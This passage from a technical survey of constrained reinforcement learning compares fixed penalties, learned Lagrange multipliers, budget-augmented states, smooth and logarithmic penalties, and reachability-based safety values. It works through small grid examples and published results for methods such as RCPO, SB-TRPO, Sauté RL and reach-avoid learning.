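Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural networks that can approximate every policy to within an error $\epsilon$. The resulting error in the occupation measure is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\epsilon$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

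A zero gap means the two *values* agree. It also implies that the constrained optimum is among the best policies for the Lagrangian at the right multiplier. Other policies can be equally good for the Lagrangian but break the constraint, as the short route does at $\lambda = 32$.

### An agent that has to be in two places

A later paper by the same four researchers, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), gives an example that shows how much this matters. An agent monitors two regions, R1 and R2, from a base R0. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Under the best policy, the agent chooses between its two moves with equal probability in every state, which divides its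 time equally among the three.

Suppose the designer pays 1 point for each step at the base and chooses fixed weights for the two regions:

- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent does best by staying in a region with that weight forever.
- If both weights are below 1, it does best by returning to the base after every visit. It then spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the two regions.
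- If one weight is 1 and the other is lower, the agent has no reason to visit the region with the lower weight.
- If both weights are 1, every step earns 1 point wherever the agent is, so all policies tie.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that no linear combination of the rewards can induce the desired policy. Strictly speaking, the last combination allows that policy but gives the agent no reason to prefer it, so the example is compatible with a zero duality gap.

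They also prove that if the learner keeps updating the multipliers and always follows the best policy for their current values, the agent's path satisfies the constraints in the long run with probability one. Its average reward is within $\eta_\lambda B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds the difference between what the agent receives and what the constraint requires. On the example grid, with exact failure probabilities and a step size of 20, $B$ is 0.05, so the loss is at most 0.025 points. The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints with some margin, and it doesn't cover stopping at some update and keeping that policy.

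Their solution is to keep updating the multiplier after training. During training, the agent learns a policy that takes both the state and the multiplier as inputs, for many values of the multiplier. The policy then stays fixed, while the multiplier continues to change with the agent's errors.

On the example grid, such a policy takes the short route when the multiplier is below 32 and the long route otherwise. If the multiplier changes after each trip, a fall raises it by 20 × 0.95 = 19 and a safe trip lowers it by 1. An agent that falls when the multiplier is 31 therefore takes the long route on its next 19 trips. The multiplier starts at 0, so a new agent has to fall at least twice before it takes the long route.

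The method meets the budget without randomising, but the agent has to detect its own violations for as long as it is in use. It also concentrates the risk in certain periods, which could matter to anyone nearby then.

### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, an influential early algorithm with a learned multiplier. RCPO learns three things at different speeds. Its estimate of the penalised values, based on the reward $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the error signal, changes fastest. The policy changes more slowly, towards higher penalised values. The multiplier $\lambda$ changes slowest, so that the other two can keep up with it.

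RCPO uses a discounted sum of errors in its value estimate, because only such a sum obeys the Bellman recursion. The designer's constraint may have a different form, such as the average torque of a motor, so RCPO updates the multiplier from the constraint itself, measured over whole episodes.

Tessler and colleagues prove that the process converges to a policy that meets the constraint if every local minimum of the discounted error also meets it. They don't claim that this policy has the highest return. Their proof also assumes that the policy converges for each value of the multiplier. On the example grid, the converged policy changes abruptly at a multiplier of 32, so the multiplier could settle at that value while the policy keeps switching.

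The test grid was a Mars rover task. The rover starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right one, and the shorter paths pass more rocks. Hitting a rock ends the episode. The settings were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Step reward | −0.01 |
| Goal reward | 0 |
| Chance of a random move | 0.05 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |
| Permitted failure probability | 0.01 or 0.5 |
| Initial multiplier | 0.6 |
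| Step size of the multiplier | 0.000025 |

A rover that never arrives loses at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 point in total. At the initial multiplier, a crash is therefore penalised less than wandering forever. The multiplier also changes slowly. If the failure probability is 0.1 above the limit, raising the multiplier by 0.1 takes 40,000 updates.

Early in training, the rover sometimes started in a random cell to help it explore. The policy and the value estimate were neural networks that took the whole grid as input. Tessler and colleagues tested the agent for 1,024 episodes at a time because the results were noisy. Even so, a policy that fails exactly 1% of the time would have a measured failure rate between about 0.7% and 1.3% in most tests.

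"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" compares RCPO with a method that optimises the same Lagrangian from whole-episode returns, without a value estimate. RCPO learned faster and varied less under both limits, and the stricter limit led to a safer path. The grid results appear only as learning curves. Both methods learned the multiplier, so the results support using a value estimate.

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) later used a small version of the same grid to compare RCPO with a method that treats the reward as another constraint. This method was required to reach a reward of −0.17, slightly below what RCPO achieved, under the same safety limit. It could also require the rover to spread its visits across part of the board, which is hard to write as a sum of errors over steps.

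The comparison with fixed weights came from six simulated robots that had to keep their average torque below 25%. Each entry gives the torque, followed by the reward:

| Robot | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26%, 1,139 |
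| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

No fixed weight kept all six robots below the 25% limit. The learned weight came close on every robot, although three of its six results were slightly above the limit. Its advantage is clearest for Swimmer, where only the weight of 100 met the limit, and it earned about a sixth of the learned weight's reward. On Walker, the agent with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times the learned weight's reward. The two fixed weights, 0.00001 and 100, were very far apart, so a designer with time to try values in between might have done better.

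### Penalising the expected excess

A penalty can select a mixture if it applies to the policy's expected error instead of to each violation. Consider a squared penalty on the excess:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = G(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\max\{0,\; F(\pi) - d\}^2$$

For shares above one half on the example grid, this is

$$J_\beta = 2 + 3.2q - \frac{\beta}{2}\,(0.1q - 0.05)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $3.2 = 0.1\,\beta\,(0.1q - 0.05)$, so the best share is

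$$q = 0.5 + \frac{320}{\beta}$$

The formula holds from $\beta = 640$ upwards. Below that, the agent always takes the short route.

| $\beta$ | Share of short routes | Failure probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| 3,200 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 3.92 |
| 32,000 | 0.51 | 0.051 | 3.63 |

The failure probability is always $32/\beta$ above the budget, because the squared penalty is almost flat near the budget. A designer can compensate by setting a lower budget. With $\beta = 3{,}200$, a budget of 0.04 gives a failure probability of exactly 0.05.

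The square has to apply to the expected value. If the designer squared each episode's excess instead, a fall would incur a penalty of $(\beta/2) \times 0.95^2$, or about $0.45\beta$, and a safe episode would incur none. That is an ordinary fixed penalty, which can't select a mixture either.

At each moment, the squared penalty acts like a multiplier of $\beta\,(F - d)$. This weight rises above 32 when the share of short routes is too high, which pushes the share down, and falls below 32 when the share is too low, which lets it rise again. Both effects push the learner towards the mixture. But the learner has to estimate $F$ from a sample of episodes, and a large $\beta$ magnifies the error of that estimate. With 500 episodes per update, the standard error of a failure probability near 0.05 is about 0.01. At $\beta = 32{,}000$, this becomes an error of about 310 in a weight that should be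 32.

Without the square, the penalty $\beta \max\{0, F - d\}$ selects a share of exactly one half for any $\beta$ above 32. But its weight jumps from 0 to $\beta$ when $F$ crosses the budget $d$, which can make a gradient-based learner overshoot in both directions.

Another option is to combine the squared penalty with a multiplier, as augmented Lagrangian methods do. With $\lambda = 32$ and a squared penalty on any deviation from the budget, the best share is one half for every positive $\beta$. The multiplier sets the right weight and the squared penalty breaks the tie, so $\beta$ can stay moderate.

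### A squared penalty on FrozenLake

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) study a squared penalty of this kind in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, writing $\beta$ where the formula above has $\beta/2$. Their agent has to explore rather than reach a goal, while a constraint limits where it goes. They measure exploration by the entropy of the agent's visits to all state-action pairs.

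Wolf and colleagues prove that the last policy of a run has an expected entropy within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value and an expected excess over the constraint of at most $\varepsilon$. This guarantee requires $\beta$ to grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of sampled trajectories to grow roughly with $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the error would take about 64 times as much data. They consider part of this requirement too pessimistic, because their experiments worked with smaller samples.

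One of these experiments uses FrozenLake, a grid world, with 10 random seeds. The comparison method learns a multiplier, and its settings came from a search for the best ones. The table shows how often the saved policies were close enough to meeting the constraint during the last 1,000 rounds of training:

| Allowed excess | Squared penalty | Learned multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.21% | 65.33% |
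| 0.01 | 92.43% | 51.01% |

The policies with a learned multiplier kept moving back and forth across the limit. The squared penalty was also easy to set, because once $\beta$ was large enough to enforce the constraint, raising it further barely changed the final entropy, although it slowed learning. Training took about 5,000 rounds at $\beta = 1$ and 10,000 at $\beta = 100$.

On a pole-balancing task with a limited track, the squared penalty kept the excess within 0.1 in 96.89% of late policies, compared with 70.03% for the learned multiplier. The squared penalty also produced more policies that swung the pole up and held it there for over 60 steps (86.11% against 41.64%). This task has continuous states, which the theorem doesn't cover.

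These results support the squared penalty as a way to get a usable final policy, but the exploration objective makes the problem easier because entropy already favours mixtures. For any fixed multiplier, a single pattern of visits is best, so the tie between two routes doesn't arise. On a board where the agent has to reach a goal, the squared penalty alone would have to maintain the mixture, and a noisy estimate of the failure probability could do more damage.

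### When the budget is zero

With a budget of zero, the best policy no longer needs to be random, and the earlier guarantees for large fixed penalties apply. But a learned multiplier can then only rise or stay the same, because the expected error can't be negative. On the example grid with a step size of 20, it rises by 2 per update until it passes 32 and then stays where it is. This does no harm there, since any value above 32 gives the long route. But if a learner makes many mistakes early on, the multiplier may get stuck at a level where the agent hardly attempts the task.

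Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, propose a method without a multiplier for this case. Like constrained policy optimisation, it limits how much the policy can change in each update. After a violation, constrained policy optimisation uses the whole change to reduce the error as much as possible. SB-TRPO requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward.

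Demanding the full reduction can trap the agent. Suppose the goal is in a room that also contains a pit, and the agent still moves partly at random. It can reduce its falls by learning to walk around the pit or by staying out of the room. If staying out reduces falls faster, the agent moves away from the room and may never learn that it could have crossed safely. Wagner and colleagues construct a small decision process in which constrained policy optimisation gets stuck in this way.

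For finite problems, an idealised version of SB-TRPO provably approaches the lowest achievable error and, among policies with that error, the highest return. On the example grid, this would be the long route. The practical algorithm replaces the exact update with a weighted average of two steps, one that lowers the error and one that raises the reward. It guarantees only local behaviour, in that a small enough step reduces the error and doesn't reduce the reward if the two aims don't conflict too much.

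The tests used simulated robots from Safety Gymnasium instead of grids, with 20 million training steps and five seeds. All the comparison methods had a budget of zero. In the table, "safe" is the share of episodes without a violation, and the reward counts every episode with a violation as 0:

| Method | Circle task, safe | Circle task, reward | Goal task, safe | Goal task, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
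| SB-TRPO | 0.99 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| RCPO | 0.90 | 10 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.81 | 11 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | −1.3 |

On the goal task, the other three methods are safer mainly because they reach almost no goals. SB-TRPO earns a useful reward but has violations in nearly a third of its episodes, despite a violation budget of zero. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards when such an agent is deployed.

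They also gave the comparison methods a positive budget of 15. On the easier tasks, the agents used the extra allowance and became less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, their rewards rose modestly, again with more violations. SB-TRPO has no setting for a positive budget, so it can't be set to target one fall in twenty on the example grid.

### One signal or two

The case for putting everything into the reward is strongest when the designer wants no violations at all. Massiani and colleagues argue that more elaborate definitions of safety are then unnecessary if the agent can always avoid failure. They also cite a Safety Gym benchmark in which fixed penalties produced useful policies that met the constraints and outperformed constrained policy optimisation. A single reward works with any standard learner and avoids a second learning process that can oscillate. Wolf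 and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods without multipliers can be easier to set up and converge faster.

This argument weakens once some risk is acceptable, because a fixed penalty gives the designer no direct control over the failure probability. On the example grid, it can produce failure rates of 0 and 0.1 but nothing in between, except by luck when the penalty is exactly 32. If the step reward changes from −1 to −2, the switching penalty rises from 32 to 74, and an agent with a fixed penalty of 50 would go back to the short route. A learned multiplier would rise to 74 by itself, but the agent would exceed its risk budget until then.

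Paternain and colleagues add that a limit is often much easier to specify than a weight, because the weight has no simple relation to the behaviour it produces. Someone without technical knowledge can discuss a limit such as "at most one fall in twenty episodes", and an inspector can check it.

Keeping the signals separate makes the requirement clearer but doesn't ensure that the trained agent meets it. The designer still has to test the exact policy that goes into use, since the average over the training run can look acceptable even when the final policy fails twice as often as allowed. Testing matters even more for the masked agents of Van Havermaet and colleagues, because only the constraint keeps them away from danger.

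On the example grid, a designer who accepts a failure rate of 0.05 and doesn't mind a random choice of route should keep a separate error signal and either save several policies to draw from at random or penalise the expected excess. If the agent must be deterministic, the simplest method is to calculate the return and failure probability of each route and pick the one with the highest return among those that fail at most 5% of the time. On grids too large to check every route, neither a fixed penalty nor a learned multiplier is sure to find the best one.

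## Penalties that depend on the whole path

A learned multiplier controls the average error over many episodes. But some limits, such as "at most one fall per trip", have to hold in every episode, and the right move can then depend on what has already happened in that episode.

Suppose the pit on the example grid sends the agent back to the start instead of ending the episode, and the designer allows one fall. An agent that sees only its current cell can always take the short route, which returns about 5.8 but leads to a second fall in 1% of episodes, or always take the long route, which returns 2. An agent that also knows whether it has fallen can take the short route first and switch to the long one after a fall. This returns 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2 + 2) = 5.4, and the agent never falls twice.

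### Carrying the remaining budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, build this memory into the state. ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".) Next to its cell, the agent sees the remaining budget $z$, which starts at $d$ and shrinks with each error:

$$z' = \frac{z - e}{\gamma_e}, \qquad \tilde r = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

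Here $\gamma_e$ is the discount on errors. The formula divides by it because the remaining budget covers more errors when later ones count for less. Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma_e = 1$ in their experiments, which leaves plain subtraction. The agent keeps its ordinary reward while the budget lasts and incurs a penalty of $n$ at every step once it has exceeded it. As written, the penalty begins one step after the violation, so if entering the pit ends the episode, the designer has to apply the penalty on entry.

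If the penalty $n$ is infinite, an optimal policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability one and has the best return of all policies that do. No learner can use an infinite penalty, but for any finite $n$ the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty version as $n$ grows. Sootla and colleagues don't say how large $n$ must be.

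The experiments used simulated robots instead of grids. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, three standard algorithms with the added budget state stayed within the limit in all their test episodes. Constrained policy optimisation and the versions with a multiplier each exceeded it in some episodes. The test covered 100 episodes for each of five seeds, and 500 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%.

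On a double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time:

- Without the penalty, the agent behaved much like one trained with no constraint.
- Without the budget in the state, it left part of the budget unspent and did worse at the task.
- Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high error. At 10,000 and 100,000 such episodes became more common again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems, since the ordinary cost per step was at most 1.

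The budget can also be changed after training. Agents trained with a budget of 60 handled budgets of 40 and 80 fairly well, with some violations, and agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 did better.

Tracking the remaining budget enlarges the state space. If every error is 1 and the limit is 2, the agent has to distinguish budgets of 2, 1, 0 and "overspent", so the 13 cells of the example grid become 52 states. Three separate limits like this would multiply the number of cells by 4³ = 64. A tabular agent must learn about each cell again at every budget level. Discounted errors add even more states, because $z$ then changes at every step even when nothing goes wrong. Sootla and colleagues concede that a multiplier can need less data than their method, which also doesn't prevent violations during training.

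On the original example grid, falling into the pit ends the episode, so any per-episode budget below 1 has the same effect as a budget of 0, and a budget of 1 permits every fall.

### Charging only the paths that break the limit

*P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) illustrates path limits with a small treasure grid. Five paths lead to the treasure, numbered P0 to P4 by how many hazard cells they cross. The limit is two hazard cells. Suppose each hazard crossed saves two moves, so the returns for P0 to P4 are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The designer wants P2, the fastest path within the limit.

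A fixed penalty per violation can't single it out. If the penalty is below 2 points, the agent takes P4. If it is above 2, the agent takes P0, and at exactly 2 all five paths tie. A limit on the expected error doesn't single it out either, because a coin toss between P0 and P4 has the same expected error and return as that path.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, also record the errors so far in the state, but they charge in proportion to the total. A path $\tau$ with return $R(\tau)$ and total error $D(\tau)$ scores

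$$\tilde R(\tau) = \begin{cases} R(\tau) & \text{if } D(\tau) \le d \\ R(\tau) - \lambda D(\tau) & \text{if } D(\tau) > d \end{cases}$$

When the agent breaks the limit, it is penalised for all its errors up to that point, and afterwards for each new one. On the treasure grid, P3 scores 8 − 3λ and P4 scores 10 − 4λ, while P2 still scores 6. P2 therefore scores highest for any λ above 1.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ also keeps the *expected* error within the limit. Let $G_{\max}$ be the best return without any constraint and $G_{\text{safe}}$ the best return of a policy that never breaks the limit. The best penalised policy scores at least $G_{\text{safe}}$, so its violating paths can contribute at most $(G_{\max} - G_{\text{safe}})/\lambda$ to the expected error. Let $\phi$ be the part of the limit left over after the paths within it have contributed as much as they can.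 The constraint then holds if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{G_{\max} - G_{\text{safe}}}{\phi}$$

On the treasure grid, an agent that always takes P2 uses the whole limit, so $\phi = 0$ and the bound is infinite. Yet any λ above 1 is enough. Raising the limit to 2.5 allows the same three paths and gives a bound of 4/0.5 = 8. The condition guarantees that the policy stays within the limit, but not that it has the best return possible within it.

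If the designer penalises only the excess, by $\lambda(D - d)$, P2 needs a λ above 2. Jiang and colleagues show that, with this penalty, every positive λ corresponds to some limit on the expected excess, and that this limit shrinks to zero as λ grows.

They compare their penalty with a multiplier on a six-state example with three paths. Two paths have a reward of 8 and an error of 5. The third has a reward of 3 and an error of 3, so it is the only one within the error limit of 4. Each path must keep a probability of at least 0.1. The third path becomes the preferred path at λ = 1.1 under their penalty, but only at λ = 2.6 under the multiplier. The multiplier also lowers the third path's score, even though that path obeys the limit.

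Both methods end up with the same policy, though, so the smaller λ doesn't improve the policy in this example. That policy has an expected reward of 4 and an expected error of 3.4 (Jiang and colleagues give 3.8). Taking the high-reward paths half the time would meet the limit exactly and raise the expected reward to 5.5.

The grid experiment uses a board with pits and random moves, an expected-error limit of 2 and five runs per method. Two learners with the path penalty met the limit after about 1,000 episodes and earned similar rewards. One of them also rejected moves whose predicted error would break the limit, so its result doesn't come from the penalty alone. Of the two earlier constrained methods, one earned more than these learners but far exceeded the limit, and the other converged last and didn't meet it. Penalty weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while a weight of 0.001 had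 almost no effect.

### Penalties that rise before the limit

A penalty that starts abruptly at the limit can make the learner overshoot, as noted earlier. Dey and colleagues replace the sharp corner at the limit with a smooth curve called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the error minus the limit. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the curve comes to the version with the corner. On the treasure grid, the penalties before weighting are:

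| Path | Return | Starts at the limit | Smooth, β = 5 | Smooth, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| P1 | 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| P2 | 6 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| P3 | 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| P4 | 10 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| Weights that select P2 | | above 2 | 2.3 to 14.6 | 3.2 to 5.3 |

The smooth penalty also applies to P2, which is within the limit. If the penalty's weight is too large, the agent switches to P1, so the designer has to avoid setting the weight too high as well as too low. The weight of the penalty that starts at the limit has no such upper bound, at least in theory.

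Although the treasure grid compares single paths, the algorithm applies the curve to the policy's expected error. It needs no budget in the state, but it can't distinguish P2 from the coin toss between P0 and P4. The curve gives the policy a definite average to settle at. With a weight of 4, the curve's slope at the limit is 2, equal to the agent's gain per violation, so the policy settles at an average of two violations. With a larger weight, the policy settles below the limit. The algorithm finds the weight during training with the same update used for a multiplier.

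Dey and colleagues prove that smoothing raises the optimal penalised cost by at most $\ln 2/\beta$ per constraint. This bound applies to the objective, not the constraint. With β = 5 and a weight of 1, the treasure grid satisfies the bound, but the best path is P4.

They tested the algorithm on eight robot tasks, using three seeds and an error limit of 25. On seven tasks, it had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. On the eighth, its average error was 27, above the limit. Some leads were small. On one driving task, it earned a reward of 15, compared with 14 for a standard algorithm with a multiplier.

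Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a logarithm instead. With $g$ for the policy's expected error minus the limit, the penalty is

$$\varphi(g) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\ln(-g) \quad \text{if } g \le -\frac{1}{\tau^2}$$

Closer to the limit and beyond it, the penalty continues as a straight line with slope $\tau$. Suppose the agent on the treasure grid can mix its paths freely, so that each extra expected violation is worth 2 points. With $\tau = 4$, the slope of the penalty reaches 2 when the average is 0.125 below the limit. The agent stops there, at an average of 1.875 violations, and gives up 0.25 points of return. This loss equals the paper's general bound of $1/\tau$ per constraint, excluding a further term for an exploration bonus that the method adds near the limit. If a violation were worth more than $\tau$ points,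 the slope of the line would be too small to stop the agent.

This penalty settles slightly below the budget, whereas the squared penalty in the previous section settles slightly above it. On all four simulated robots with speed limits, its mean error was below the limit, and its mean return was 3% to 28% higher than that of TRPO with a multiplier. The clearest gain was in stability. On HalfCheetah, where the limit was 450, the error was 432 ± 16, compared with 515 ± 294 for TRPO with a multiplier (95% intervals from six seeds). The method also includes the exploration bonus, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the early penalty.

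### Scoring the worst step

A designer can also ignore totals and judge a path by its worst moment. This needs a signed distance $g(s)$, which is positive outside the hazard, grows with the distance from it, and is negative inside. The value of a cell is the best worst-case distance the agent can secure from there:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t} g(s_t)$$

The idea comes from a branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. When moves are deterministic, the value obeys a recursion that *CrossSafe* (2026) writes as

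$$V(s) = \min\big\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\big\}$$

The ordinary Bellman equation adds the next value to the reward, whereas this one takes the smaller of the current distance and the smallest distance still to come, which carries the minimum backwards along the path.

Suppose a row of seven cells has a hazard in cell 4, which the agent can enter and leave. Cell 3 slopes, so an agent that steps onto it slides into the hazard. The goal is cell 7.

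| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (slope) | Cell 4 (hazard) | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed distance | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Worst-step value | 3 | 2 | **−1** | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Goal margin | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Reach-avoid value | **−1** | **−1** | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cell 3 lies outside the hazard, but its value is min{1, −1} = −1, so the recursion identifies it as unviable without the designer having marked it.

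A learner can't rely on this recursion as it stands. If every table entry started at −100, it would stay there, because the minimum of any distance and −100 is −100. *λ-Reachability* (2026) credits Fisac and colleagues with the usual remedy, a discount that acts as the probability that the episode continues:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\big\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\big\}$$

This version has a single solution, and the learner approaches it from any starting table. But the discount can make a dangerous state look safe, just as it weakens a delayed penalty. On a slope of four cells with $\gamma = 0.9$, the values from the bottom up are −0.80, −0.52, −0.17 and +0.25. The top cell looks safe because its value is positive, but an agent there is certain to slide into the hazard. A survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), lists the mismatch between discounted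 and true solutions among the field's open problems. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted update intended to keep the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the right place.

### Adding a goal

An agent that maximises the worst-step value has no reason to go anywhere. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, add a second margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive at the goal and negative elsewhere. With the signs used here, their recursion is

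$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max\big\{\, \ell(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\big\} \Big\}$$

The agent can count the goal now or continue, and the distance to the hazard caps the result either way. A positive value means the agent can reach the goal without first entering the hazard. In the row, cell 1 has a worst-step value of 3 but a reach-avoid value of −1, because the agent can stay safe there forever but can't reach the goal safely.

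Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted form of this recursion is conservative. On an open stretch with $\gamma = 0.9$, a cell four moves from the goal gets −0.25, although the agent can easily reach the goal from there. The error disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The recursion also ignores what happens after the agent arrives. If the goal were on the slope in cell 3, cell 1 would have a reach-avoid value of 1, because the agent reaches the goal one move before the hazard. In *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) handle this case by solving two problems in turn. They first compute the worst-step value of every cell, written $V_A$, and then solve the reach-avoid problem with a new goal margin:

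$$\tilde\ell(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\, V_A(s)\}$$

A goal now counts only if the agent can stay safe afterwards. On the slope, the new margin is min{1, −1} = −1, so cell 1 gets −1 as well. Similarly, in tasks with two goals, reaching one counts only as much as the agent's chance of still reaching the other, measured by the other goal's value. In general, to act on these values, the agent must also remember its best goal margin and its worst distance so far. The paper proves that remembering more would not help.

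In their grid demonstration, agents trained on the plain reach-avoid value avoided the obstacle but sometimes finished where a later collision was unavoidable. Agents trained on the new value reached the goal and stayed safe. On simulated robots and an F-16, their algorithm came first or second on every task against ten others, including the smooth penalty of Dey and colleagues. It kept its lead on a running robot with moderate noise added to its movements. At the highest noise level, all methods did equally badly on the task of reaching a goal and staying safe. The noise results show the best of three seeds, so typical performance may be lower.

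### What reward can't buy back

If the designer raises the goal margin in the row from 1 to a million, cell 1 keeps its value, because the minimum of a million and −1 is still −1. In an ordinary return, which adds rewards together, a goal reward of a million would outweigh a penalty of 1,000. Because this method takes the minimum instead, no later reward can make up for a violation.

For the same reason, the value does not reflect most of what a return measures. A path of 100 moves scores the same as a path of 8 if both reach the goal safely, and a path with ten steps in the hazard scores the same as a path with one.

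Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bring the sum of rewards back and cap it with the worst-step value of the agent's own policy. Leaving aside the discount and an opponent that disturbs the agent, their value of a move is

$$Q(s,a) = \min\big\{\, r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],\; Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \,\big\}$$

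A move with a task value of 1,000 and a safety value of −1 gets −1. But a safe move with a task value of 9 and a safety value of 3 gets only 3, so the agent would prefer extra distance to extra reward unless the designer scales the distances to match the returns. The agent learns both values together, but it learns the safety value faster. Rao and colleagues report almost no violations when they tested the trained agents on continuous control tasks.

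These methods fit less well when the designer accepts some risk. On the example grid, the agent can fall into the pit from the slippery crossing. If the recursion assumes the worst landing cell, the crossing scores −1 whether the agent slips one time in ten or one time in a million. When every route carries some risk, they all score −1, so the agent cannot use the value to choose the least dangerous one.

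If the recursion averages over the landing cells instead, the expected value after the crossing is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. The slippery cell is at distance 1 from the pit, so the crossing scores min{1, 1.7} = 1. The long route passes next to the pit, so it also scores 1. With this averaging, a positive value no longer means that the agent is safe. Rao and colleagues average this way, as do Sharpless and colleagues, who say that guarantees under random moves need more work. Neither version yields the failure probability, so neither can express a limit of one fall in twenty.

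### Labelling dangerous cells in MiniGrid

*A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) uses the worst-step value only to decide when an agent may explore. The agent must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle that moves up and down in a grid world built with the MiniGrid toolkit.

1. The agent first trains for 4,000 episodes on a 10-by-10 practice board where collisions do no harm. It acts at random 60% of the time.
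2. Each state gets the smallest signed distance to the obstacle over the next two steps of the recorded path. A negative value marks the state as dangerous.
3. A classifier learns to recognise dangerous states from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them. Its accuracy was 92%.
4. On a new board, the agent explores freely until the classifier raises an alarm. It then follows a hand-written rule that makes it wait or leave the obstacle's path.

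The labels describe what happened on recorded paths, many of them random, rather than what the best policy could have achieved. A state counts as dangerous if careless moves from it lead to a collision, and this definition suits a filter for random exploration.

Entezami and colleagues tested the method on three random 15-by-15 boards, with 2,000 training episodes and 20 runs each. The table shows the share of training episodes that ended in a collision:

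| Board | Q-learning | Q-learning with alarm | SARSA | SARSA with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

The agents with the alarm also reached the goal more often on every board. On the first board, they reached it in 86% of episodes, compared with 68% for Q-learning. Part of the improvement may come from the hand-written rule, because only that rule could make the agent stand still. The method needs a harmless practice board with similar dynamics. Entezami and colleagues warn against relying on the method alone in sensitive fields such as medicine, because the classifier can miss a dangerous state.

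## Measuring safety and progress, and penalties that miss the hazard

Entezami and colleagues reported collisions and arrivals at the goal separately. Training return is a poor substitute for these measures because it includes the penalty, so changing P can change the return even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. On the example grid, the expected return drops as P rises towards 32, although the agent still takes the short route and falls just as often. Between P = 31 and P = 33, the best return drops only from 2.1 to 2, but the agent goes from one fall in ten episodes to none.

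Scoring every agent with the same penalty P makes their scores comparable, but the ranking then depends on the size of P. Raising P from 20 to 50 lowers the short route's score from 3.2 to 0.2, so it falls below the long route's score.

### Four separate measures

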